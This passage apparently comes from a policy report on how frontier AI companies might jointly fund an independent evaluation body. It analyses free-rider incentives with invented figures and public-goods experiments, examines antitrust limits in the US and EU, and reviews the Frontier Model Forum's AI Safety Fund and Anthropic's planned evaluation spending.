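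Companies have such motives too. A company may want credit for its donation or a say in what the body tests. If A cut its payment by only half the foundation's grant, the budget would rise to $35 million. But Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, a dollar from outside can displace less than a dollar of their own payments, exactly a dollar, or more.

The foundation would do better to offer its money as a match. If it adds 33 cents to each dollar A pays, A's dollar buys $1.33 of evaluation. A still pays $30 million, the foundation pays $10 million and the budget reaches $40 million. The government grant per test method in the earlier five-company example works the same way, because it lowers the price of another unit.

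### Targets and refunds

Part of the trouble with a variable budget is that one missing dollar hardly matters, but a funding target can change that. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses a scheme in which each person pledges any amount towards something with a fixed cost, such as a streetlight. If the pledges cover the cost, the group buys the streetlight. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

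Suppose the firms pledge exactly the $40 million that the body costs, with A pledging $12 million, B $10 million, C $8 million, D and E $4 million each, and F $2 million. If A pledges even one dollar less, the body does not go ahead, and A loses something worth $30 million to save $12 million. Every other firm would also lose more than it saved, so none wants to pledge less, and none wants to pledge more because the body is already fully funded.

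Many other divisions are just as stable. Firm A could pledge nothing while B pledged $15 million, C $12 million, D $6 million, E $5 million and F $2 million. A target can thus get the body funded without settling how much each firm should pay, and a firm that expects others to be generous will try to pledge little.

Pledging nothing is also stable, because A would have to put up $40 million by itself to make a difference. Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible players would avoid this outcome. In a version of their example, a body costs $10 million and two firms each value it at $6 million. Neither would pledge more than $6 million, so a pledge below $4 million is bound to fail. A somewhat higher pledge might succeed, and is refunded if it does not, so both firms pledge more than $4 million.

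The paper's first theorem generalises this. Once players rule out pledges that are never better and sometimes worse than another pledge, and allow for small mistakes by the others, the only equilibria left are in the core. The core is the set of outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by breaking away and using its own money. For the $40 million body, the core contains every way of splitting the cost in which no firm pays more than the body is worth to that firm.

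The theorem assumes that all players know what the good is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. A little uncertainty does not weaken the result much. With more uncertainty, each player weighs the savings from a smaller pledge against a greater risk of missing the target, and the good may go unfunded. Frontier companies can hardly estimate what an evaluation body is worth to themselves, let alone to their rivals.

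The scheme also fails if the collector spends whatever comes in. At a budget of $100 million, A could contribute $1 million less and lose only about $300,000 of benefit. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to collect in rounds. The first round pays for one streetlight or none, the second for another, and collection ends when a round falls short. A shared evaluation body could first set a funding target for developing test methods, then one for a team of testers, then one for a second team. The proof for several rounds needs stronger assumptions about how players reason than the proof for one round.

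A single all-or-nothing target of $100 million would be simpler, but few companies would believe it would be enforced. If pledges reached $90 million, someone would surely find a way to use the money to open a slightly smaller body.

### Everyone signs or nobody does

A minimum-participation clause sets a target for how many firms sign, not how much money they contribute. Suppose the six firms agree on a $100 million body, with A paying $30 million, B $25 million and so on down to F's $5 million. Without such a clause, the agreement would collapse because firms gain by leaving. If F leaves and the other five continue with $95 million, F saves $5 million and loses only about $0.3 million of benefit. Even A would gain by leaving, because it would save $30 million and lose only $10.7 million of benefit.

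Now suppose the agreement takes effect only if all six sign. If F refuses, the group goes back to the $30 million that A pays alone. F would then lose about $6 million of benefit to save $5 million, so it signs, and so do the other five.

However, the clause has to be believable. If F refuses, the other five would still gain by going ahead without it, and F knows this. The clause also gives every firm a veto over a gain of about $50 million, and that veto is tempting to use. Olson considered a scheme in which a good is provided only if every member pledges. He saw no likelihood that it would work, since any member could demand a bribe for signing and all of them would have the same idea.

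Olson reaches the opposite conclusion from Bagnoli and Lipman because they analyze different games. In Bagnoli and Lipman's game, people pledge once, at the same time, without bargaining. In Olson's, members can hold out and see what the others offer. A firm deadline would bring real companies closer to Bagnoli and Lipman's game, provided they expected nobody to extend it. Requiring only five of the six signatures would remove each firm's veto, but each firm would then want to be the one that stays out.

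Experiments suggest that refunds help less than one might hope. In 1986, Robyn Dawes and colleagues gave each member of a group of seven $5 to keep or give away. If enough members gave, all seven received $10, including those who had kept their $5. In a second version, givers got their $5 back if too few people gave. A third version had no refund, but if the group succeeded, those who had kept their $5 received only $5 more, so they ended up with the same $10 as the givers.

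| Share of people who gave | Three givers needed | Five givers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | 51% | 64% |
| Refund if too few give | 61% | 65% |
| No advantage from keeping the $5 | 86% | 93% |

When the group needed five givers, the refund made almost no difference, and about 4.6 people gave on average. People seem to have worried less about wasting their $5 than about missing the chance to keep it and still get the $10. Players could give only all of their $5 or nothing, so the experiment did not directly test Bagnoli and Lipman's scheme. Still, it suggests that a shared body would gain more from withholding seals and warnings from companies that do not pay than from promising refunds to those that do.

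### Whether small groups do better

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests, because each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to make paying for everyone worthwhile, and organising costs more. His evidence on small groups is rather thin. For example, he cites a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others 14. This suggests that small committees get more done, but it has little to do with who pays for shared things.

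Olson's first reason depends on whether each firm's benefit shrinks as the group grows. If equal firms divide a fixed total benefit of $100 million, six fund a body of $16.7 million, ten fund one of $10 million and a hundred fund one of $1 million. If instead a seventh firm joins A to F, values evaluation as much as F does and does not reduce the others' benefit, A's stake is unchanged and it still pays $30 million. The efficient budget rises to $105 million, so the group falls further short of it, but no firm gets less evaluation than before.

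Olson acknowledged in a footnote that a large group could get a small amount of a good in this way, but dismissed the case as trivial in practice. The case does matter for a published test method, though less for a testing team, because each additional firm lengthens the queue.

Economists have tested the effect of group size with a simple game. Each player divides some tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account is worth one token to its owner, while a token in the group account gives every member of the group a fraction of a token. If this fraction is 0.3, a selfish player contributes nothing, because each token contributed returns only 0.3 to that player. But a group of ten would do best if everyone contributed everything, because each token contributed is worth 3 to the group. Firm A is in the same position when the budget is $100 million, because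 another dollar of budget is then worth 30 cents to it.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten students over ten rounds, with individual returns of 0.3 and 0.75. They found that larger groups did worse when the individual return fell as the group grew. When the return was held constant, size had no significant effect, and the groups of ten gave slightly more, if anything. In a 1984 experiment they ran with Thomas, groups of four contributed 19% of their tokens and groups of ten 33% at a return of 0.3. At 0.75, the figures were 57% and 59%.

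Because groups of four and ten are both small, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Paying so many people would have been expensive, so most played for up to three extra points on their course grade and made their decisions over several weeks. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share than groups of four and ten. At 0.75, size made no significant difference.

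When the return was 0.03, groups of 40 contributed about as little as groups of four had at 0.3. In both cases, a token in the group account was worth 1.2 tokens to the group as a whole. The students apparently paid some attention to the group's gain as well as their own, which Olson's third premise does not allow for.

These results support the claim that people contribute less when a contribution brings less back to them, but they count against a general rule that small groups do better. Five or six companies have an advantage if each has a large stake in the result, or if they can agree more easily than fifty could. Otherwise, being a small group does not help them, as the example of the $40 million body shows.

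### Punishing free riders

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would pay to punish those who contribute too little. They put 112 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to the group project paid every member 0.4 tokens. The students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with a second stage, in which they saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

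A selfish student would never punish anyone, because punishing costs money and earns nothing. Other selfish students would foresee this and contribute nothing, just as they would without the second stage. To keep students from building reputations, Fehr and Gächter reshuffled some of the groups after each round. They kept the other groups together but changed the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that nobody could track a particular person.

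The students did punish, and they punished members more heavily the further their contributions fell below those of cooperative members. In the reshuffled groups, contributions averaged 58% of the tokens when punishment was possible, two to four times as much as when it was not. According to a working paper on the same experiment (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 53% to 75% of the students contributed nothing in the final round when punishment was not possible, while 82.5% of those in fixed groups contributed everything they had when it was.

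The students saw exactly what each person had given, and the punishment hurt only the person being punished. A shared evaluation body could show what each member gave by publishing its accounts, but it would be harder to punish one company without hurting anyone else. If the members refused to test the company's models, they would put the public at risk, and if they cut their own payments, they would hurt each other as well. Withholding a seal or a members' discount comes closer to punishing only that company.

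### Students and companies

Companies probably behave more like Olson's selfish members than students do. The students in Zurich earned about $32 each for two hours, whereas a company deciding on $30 million a year will think about it for longer and employs people to notice when someone else would pay. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment largely to anger. A manager may be angry with a rival too, but would have to explain to the board why the company is spending money to punish it.

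Some frontier companies might behave less selfishly than the students in public goods experiments. Anthropic has publicly asked for pooled funding, and people who joined an AI company because they worry about AI may care about the total amount of evaluation, whoever gets the credit. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2011) reviews many studies of conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. A company that would pay its share if its rivals paid theirs is a conditional cooperator, and a minimum-participation clause suits it.

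Companies can also talk to each other within the limits of competition law, sign binding contracts and remember who paid last year, which most experiments don't let students do. Talking alone can make a large difference. In a 1977 experiment by Dawes and others, 31% of the members of eight-person groups cooperated when they could not communicate, compared with 71% when they could discuss the decision first. The low contributions in the last rounds of many experiments are therefore a poor guide to what companies will pay when they can negotiate, but they are a reason to doubt informal promises that nobody enforces.

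The most serious difference is in what the participants know. The experimenters tell each student exactly what a token in the group account will pay, but nobody can tell a frontier company how much an evaluation body would reduce the risk of an accident, or what that reduction is worth. A company that sincerely values the body at $5 million looks the same as one that values it at $30 million and wants somebody else to pay.

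## How rivalry and competition law affect joint funding

A company can leave this year's bill to the others by understating what evaluation is worth to it, but it will deal with the same few companies next year, and they will remember what it did. The companies also compete for customers, and the law limits what competitors may agree on.

### Paying year after year

Suppose six equal firms can each pay $10 million a year into a shared evaluation body, and each payment benefits every firm by $4 million (these figures are also invented). If all six pay, each gains 6 × 4 − 10 = $14 million. A firm that keeps its money while the other five pay gains 5 × 4 = $20 million. If nobody pays, nobody gains anything. Within a single year, a firm is $6 million better off keeping its money, whatever the others do.

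Now suppose the choice comes round every year with no fixed end, and one default makes all six stop paying for good. Let δ be the weight that a firm puts on the next year. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. A firm that always pays can then expect

14 + 14δ + 14δ² + … = 14 / (1 − δ)

A firm that defaults gets $20 million once and nothing afterwards. Paying is worthwhile if

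14 / (1 − δ) ≥ 20, so δ ≥ 0.30

A firm that defaults gains an extra $6 million now but loses $14 million in every later year, so only a very impatient firm would do it.

A weight above 0.30 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Six firms that have never paid can continue that way forever, since none gains by starting alone. Cooperation also requires that the firms not know which year will be the last. If they knew, none would pay in that year, so nobody could deter a firm from skipping the year before by threatening to stop paying. None would then pay in that year either, and so on back to the first.

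The threat to stop for good is also hard to believe, because the defaulter knows that the other five could carry on after one default and gain $10 million each. A milder threat, that everyone suspends payment for one year and then resumes, is more credible. Defaulting would then gain a firm $6 million now and cost it $14 million next year, so the required weight is 6/14, or about 0.43.

The firms also have to notice the default. If it stayed hidden for two years, the defaulter would collect $20 million twice, and even the threat to stop for good would need a weight of 0.55. Six firms will quickly notice a missing $10 million, but they may take much longer to notice that a member who pays its dues is giving the evaluators poor access to its models.

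### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each firm has cared only about its own gain. Suppose instead that each firm subtracts half of its rivals' average gain from its own, because a stronger rival takes some of its customers.

- If all six pay, each firm gains $14 million and so do its rivals. The firm counts this as 14 − 7 = 7.
- If one firm defaults, it gains $20 million, while the five that paid gain 5 × 4 − 10 = $10 million each. The defaulter counts this as 20 − 5 = 15.
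- If nobody pays, everyone still counts zero.

The condition becomes

7 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15, so δ ≥ 8/15, or about 0.53

Rivalry halves the value of cooperating and makes defaulting more attractive, because the defaulter also gains an advantage over the firms that paid. A one-year suspension no longer deters default, since a firm gains 8 by defaulting and loses 7 from the suspension. A two-year suspension works only if firms weight next year's payoffs at 0.68 or more of this year's.

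| Share of rivals' average gain that a firm subtracts | Weight on next year needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| A quarter | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.53 |
| Three quarters | 0.72 |
| All | 1.00 |

A firm in the last row cares only about its lead. It will never pay, because every firm values next year at least slightly less than this year.

Frontier companies are probably in the middle of the table, and their position depends on what they have to contribute. Ten million dollars hardly affects who builds the best model. Giving evaluators time with a model might, because the 20 business days that the evaluators' AEF-1 standard recommends are nearly half of the roughly two months between releases. A company could therefore be happy to pay its dues but still resent each day the evaluators spend with its model. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal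 agreement* that senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

If AI companies compete on safety, the company with the best safety record gives up part of its advantage by helping to pay for its rivals' evaluations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always tried to get AI companies to compete in this way.

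### How much the next year counts

The weight a company gives to next year combines an ordinary discount with the chance that the arrangement will still matter by then. A company that wants a 10% return and is certain to be in the same position next year has a weight of 1/1.1, or 0.91. Impatience alone would have to be extreme to undermine cooperation, since the company would have to require an 88% return for the weight to fall to 0.53. But if the company thinks there is only an even chance that the fund will still matter to it in a year, its weight is 0.5/1.1, or 0.45. At that weight, it would keep paying if there were no rivalry between the firms, but rivalry would lead it to stop.

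A race that looks decisive could produce such odds. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If a company expects the first lab that automates its research to leave the rest behind, it has little reason to fear exclusion from a fund in two years' time, so it will put less weight on the future. It will also care more about its lead, which raises the weight it would have to put on the future to keep contributing.

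The same belief can make evaluation more valuable. Amodei concluded from the acceleration that companies should slow down and let outsiders check them. If each payment were worth $6 million to every firm instead of $4 million, the required weight would fall from 0.30 to 0.13 without rivalry and from 0.53 to 0.35 with rivalry. A frightening race could therefore help or hurt a shared fund, depending on whether executives are more afraid of the technology or of falling behind their rivals.

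Financial distress has no such upside. A company that may run out of money within a year gains little from a promise of cooperation after that year, and a buyer may not honour the company's commitments.

Frequent payments help a great deal. An annual weight of 0.45 is equivalent to 0.82 per quarter, well above the 0.53 threshold, so quarterly dues could sustain cooperation where annual dues would fail, provided the other companies can spot a missed payment and respond within the quarter. Cooperating on other matters helps too, because a company that defaults on the fund may also lose its rivals' warnings about new attacks.

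Cross-ownership probably softens the rivalry, because a firm that owns part of a rival shares in the rival's gains and has less reason to object to them. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, according to the commentary *The "Safety" Cartel*.

### Hold-outs and small coalitions

Olson expected hold-outs to demand a bribe for signing, and among six firms the bribe could be large. Suppose five firms have agreed to pay and are waiting for the sixth. The sixth firm's $10 million contribution would give the other five $20 million of benefit in total, but would cost the firm $6 million after subtracting its own $4 million benefit. It can therefore ask for any concession worth between $6 million and $20 million, such as lower dues or a say over the tests.

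The other five could go ahead without the sixth, but then each of them would also be tempted to leave. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which models how many countries will join a pollution treaty when no government can force them to. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, members do what is best for them as a group, and everyone foresees how they will react to a departure.

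The same test applied to the six firms, without rivalry, gives these results:

| Firms that pay | Gain of each firm that pays | Gain of each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$2 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $2 million | $12 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $16 million |
| 5 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 6 | $14 million | – |

Only a coalition of three firms is stable. If one of the three left, the other two would lose money by paying and would stop, so the one that left would gain nothing. A fourth firm has no reason to join, because it would gain $6 million as a member but gains $12 million as an outsider. The six firms together gain $42 million, half of what they would gain if all of them paid.

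Rivalry enlarges the coalition. Suppose each firm subtracts half of its rivals' average gain from its own. With three payers, each would gain $2 million while its rivals gained an average of $8 million, so the three would prefer to have no fund. With four payers, each would be slightly better off than without the fund, but the fund would collapse if any of them left.

Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members only when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve separately. The result was similar for repeated dealings when countries could not commit to punishments they would later prefer to call off. Barrett's model predicts less cooperation than the calculation that gave 0.30 because that calculation relied on five firms abandoning a fund that still benefited them.

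Some of Barrett's assumptions fit frontier companies badly. Countries have no court above them, but companies can sign a five-year contract that a judge will enforce. Such a contract keeps members from leaving, though it doesn't bind a company that never signs. A shared body can also deny outsiders its seal and its testers' time, and a government can threaten to legislate if too few companies join. Barrett's result, like Olson's argument, therefore applies mainly to benefits the body cannot withhold from outsiders.

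Barrett's model also assumes that each contribution helps regardless of what the others do. But Amodei argued in November that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If evaluation were worthless unless all six firms took part, no firm would benefit from leaving, because its $14 million gain would fall to zero. Real evaluation combines both cases, since every payment adds to the available test methods, but one careless company can cause an accident on its own.

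Six companies signed the White House Accord, while others at the meeting, including Microsoft's chief executive, did not, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This is poor evidence that a fund could attract six members. The accord sets up no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each signatory pays for scrutiny of its own systems but not of its rivals' systems.

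### Standards that burden smaller rivals

Cooperation can also harm outsiders. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. This is often easier than driving rivals out with low prices, because a price war loses the attacker money straight away, whereas weakened rivals charge more or sell less from the start.

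Suppose a new safety standard costs every AI company $20 million a year. A company with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents per subscriber, and one with a million subscribers pays $20. If the small company leaves the market and the large one can then charge each subscriber $1 more a year, the large company collects an extra $100 million a year, $80 million more than it spends on the standard.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this argument to Anthropic, which adopted embedded evaluators on its own and wants governments to require them of its competitors. The opinion piece argues that this burden becomes an advantage once the state extends it to everyone else. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce competition law. He said that regulation combined with an exemption from that law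 "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a company that sincerely fears AI would ask for the same rule, because evaluating one lab does little about the others. The details of a proposal are better evidence than its author's motives. The size thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt almost every small company. Basing contributions on revenue would also remove most of the advantage in the example, because the small company would pay 20 cents per subscriber too. Leading companies deserve more suspicion if they want every company to pay the same amount, or want a test that suits their own models.

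### Secrets inside a shared evaluator

A shared evaluator learns things about each client that the others would want to know. To test a model before release, it has to know roughly when the release is due and what the model can do. Even an honest tester may reuse one client's idea while working for another, and a rival can hire the tester.

The leading company would lose the most if confidential information leaked to rivals through a shared evaluation body, and it has the least to learn from them, so it may stay out even if it values evaluation highly. The body can reassure it with separate teams for each company, private reports and a waiting period before testers can join a rival. But testers are scarce, and keeping them from moving between companies gives up part of the saving from sharing them.

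Leaks can also create legal trouble. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts recently considered software that recommends prices to competing sellers, and both asked whether it pooled the sellers' non-public information. An evaluator that tells each company only about its own model is very different from such software, but it would be more similar if it also told members how far along their rivals were.

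### What competition law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because read literally it would cover almost any contract. They condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, above all agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private parties who win can normally collect three times their losses.

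Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a similar distinction between agreements that have the object of restricting competition and those that have only that effect. It prohibits both, but the European Commission does not have to prove any effect when the object is harmful, as with price fixing. An agreement can still be exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission can also pursue exchanges of information and concerted practices, in which companies coordinate without an agreement.

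Joint payment for tests normally gets the more lenient treatment in both systems. Companies that share the cost of a virology test still set their own prices and release dates, and each may pay less than it would alone. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, and expects a court to view them very differently.

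A fund's specific terms can still create risks under competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of labs that promise not to undercut each other's prices so that all of them can afford safety work. Courts could treat this as price fixing, however good the intention. If a fund buys evaluations for all the large customers, an agreement among its members to cap what testers are paid would also be risky, because the members would be acting together as buyers.

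Safety may be a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public. One competition specialist surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. A shared body would therefore be wise to cite its benefits to competition, such as cheaper testing and better information for buyers, as well as the accidents it may prevent.

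### Two industry bodies in court

Joint refusals to deal are riskier than joint funding. The classic American example involves the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of gas burners. Its laboratories tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its ceramic burner twice and never got the seal. The company alleged that the laboratories used no objective standard, that its competitors influenced the decisions and that its burner was at least as safe as approved ones. It also alleged that Peoples Gas and other members refused to supply gas for unapproved burners, which made them useless to customers.

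Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), holding that the alleged joint refusal to supply gas would be illegal by its nature. Because it was reviewing a dismissal, the Court had to take the allegations as true, and it never decided whether the tests were fair. In 1985 it narrowed the rule on such refusals, and courts now condemn them outright mainly when the group has market power or controls something competitors need.

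A seal of approval for AI models would probably be lawful if customers could ignore it. It would be legally riskier for Nvidia and the large cloud companies to agree to refuse chips or servers to developers without the seal, because every developer needs computing power. Each supplier has much more legal freedom to make that choice alone.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how one member can misuse a body that has no bad intentions. The society (ASME) published a boiler safety code that most US states had made law. The code required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until Hydrolevel, which made one with a time delay, won an important customer from it.

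An executive of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. ASME forwarded the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that a device with a time delay was unsafe. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

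The Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though ASME had not approved the scheme and did not benefit from it, because the men had acted with the authority it appeared to give them. A shared evaluation body that lets a Google employee interpret its standards for an OpenAI model would run the same risk. Member companies can supply technical advice, but people who work for none of them should decide which models pass.

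Open membership is not enough to prevent abuse. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. They won the vote, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1988. A company that wanted to block a rival's model could pack an evaluation body in the same way, so an appeals process and limits on each company's votes also matter.

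### Protection and advance guidance

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research and testing extra protection by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason. Participants who notify the authorities in advance can be liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses, and can sometimes recover their legal fees if they win. Felstead thinks joint work on test protocols and the exchange of technical benchmarks would probably qualify. The act does not cover market allocation, restrictions on members' marketing or distribution, or unnecessary exchanges of information about prices and costs.

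Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004, including when they check products against their own standards. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. A standards body run by three large labs might fail the balance requirement, and even if it passed, the act would not protect the labs.

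EU guidelines offer similar reassurance. A standards agreement will normally be lawful if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The EU also has a general exemption for joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest AI companies may well exceed this, in which case they have to assess the agreement individually.

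Companies that want more certainty can ask in advance for a business review letter from the US Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. In a business review letter, the department may say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions and does not bind private plaintiffs.

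The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Their 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which said that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to cause companies legal trouble, remains useful.

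In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said it was considering an update of the cybersecurity guidance and would meet any frontier lab that asked. None had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Companies have since approached Congress and regulators, but to ask for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

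Most of the specialists surveyed by the Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption from competition law, and many wanted guidance. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". A Senate bill would provide a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. As described, the bill would not cover a fund that pays evaluators, though such a fund probably does not need an exemption.

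### Funding evaluation and agreeing to slow down

Felstead concludes that most safety collaboration between AI labs, including joint testing and incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge, but legal uncertainty discourages labs from trying. Felstead proposes a wider research act, an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, new guidelines with a safe harbour, and more use of business reviews.

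The legal analysis is more convincing than the claim about what keeps the labs from setting up a fund. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption from competition law. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September 2026 that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. A company that badly wanted to join a fund and worried about the law would have had good reason to ask for a business review. Nobody has asked, and one explanation, from Felstead, is that the department might decline to answer and leave the company more exposed than before. Still, competition law looks more like a convenient reason not to set up a fund than the main obstacle.

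An agreement to slow development carries much greater legal risk because it restricts output. Felstead considers a scheme in which every lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause some of its work if any lab's model fails a test. The shared auditor is easy to defend, but the promise is harder to defend because one company's failure would hold back another company's product. An independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but Felstead does not claim that they would.

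In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development. Their main evidence is an essay by Amodei and the approving replies that other executives posted the same day. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to collective restraint. Public statements of agreement may be weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit shows that support from regulators would not stop customers from suing.

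A shared body can test every member's model and publish the results, while each company decides for itself how to respond. This lowers the fund's legal risk but makes the evaluations less useful, because a company can release its model despite an alarming report. The government can address this by legally requiring companies to pause, since complying with such a requirement does not violate competition law.

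## What frontier AI companies have paid for, together and separately

Frontier companies have set up a common fund for AI safety research once, in October 2023, and it was small. One of those companies has since announced plans to spend, by itself, about a hundred times as much on evaluation. Foundations and governments pay for much of the other outside work. In December 2026, six companies each promised to hire their own auditors within the month.

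### The AI Safety Fund

The fund began at the Frontier Model Forum, through which several frontier companies now share warnings. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the Forum's four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and its philanthropic partners committed over $10 million. The partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation (which intended to give but had not yet formally committed), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund was mainly meant to pay independent researchers to develop ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

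The companies announced only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one gave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts the fund at $12 million. Philanthropists gave part of that, so the four companies averaged less than $3 million each, or at most about $1 million a year since the fund began.

The companies first chose a nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, to administer the fund with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then. The Forum's board consists of one employee from each of its six member companies, so the companies now oversee the fund much more directly than they did at the start.

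The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. Grants averaged about $400,000 across the two rounds. The first round covered biosafety tests, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities and ways to detect deceptive behaviour in AI. The second added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

SecureBio used one of these grants to develop its virology test. Another went to Nemesys Insights, which wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and matched them to the steps an attacker would need to take. Companies are most likely to underfund goods like these tests, which others can use without contributing. The European Commission, for example, will use SecureBio's questions but is not one of the fund's donors.

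The AI Safety Fund is the closest the companies have come to a shared evaluation body, but its grants paid only for research on how to evaluate models. They did not cover regular evaluation of the donors' own models, which costs more in the long run because it recurs with every release.

After the two rounds, at most $2.8 million of the $12 million is left, before any administrative costs. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects", according to its page *AI Safety Fund*. In 2023 the companies expected other partners to contribute, but the page still lists the same four companies and the same philanthropic partners. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not on the list.

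The Forum is also small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and show "clear intentions to contribute". The annual report does not list membership dues. If the six members had supplied all the 2025 revenue in equal shares, each would have paid $500,000. That is slightly less than the top salary in METR's job postings, which Business Standard reports as $503,000.

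### Anthropic's billion

Anthropic and Accenture announced a much larger agreement on 18 September 2026. Anthropic plans to put in at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture expects to match that minimum, which would bring the total to at least $2 billion. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

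The billion dollars is what Anthropic expects to invest in "building capacity", not the price of a contract. It could include spending on Anthropic's own staff and on the systems it needs to let outsiders work safely inside the company. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, but it is unclear how much of the billion Accenture will receive. These doubts hardly matter for the comparison, because even a tenth of the expected spending would be $20 million a year, at least 20 times what the average company can have given to the AI Safety Fund.

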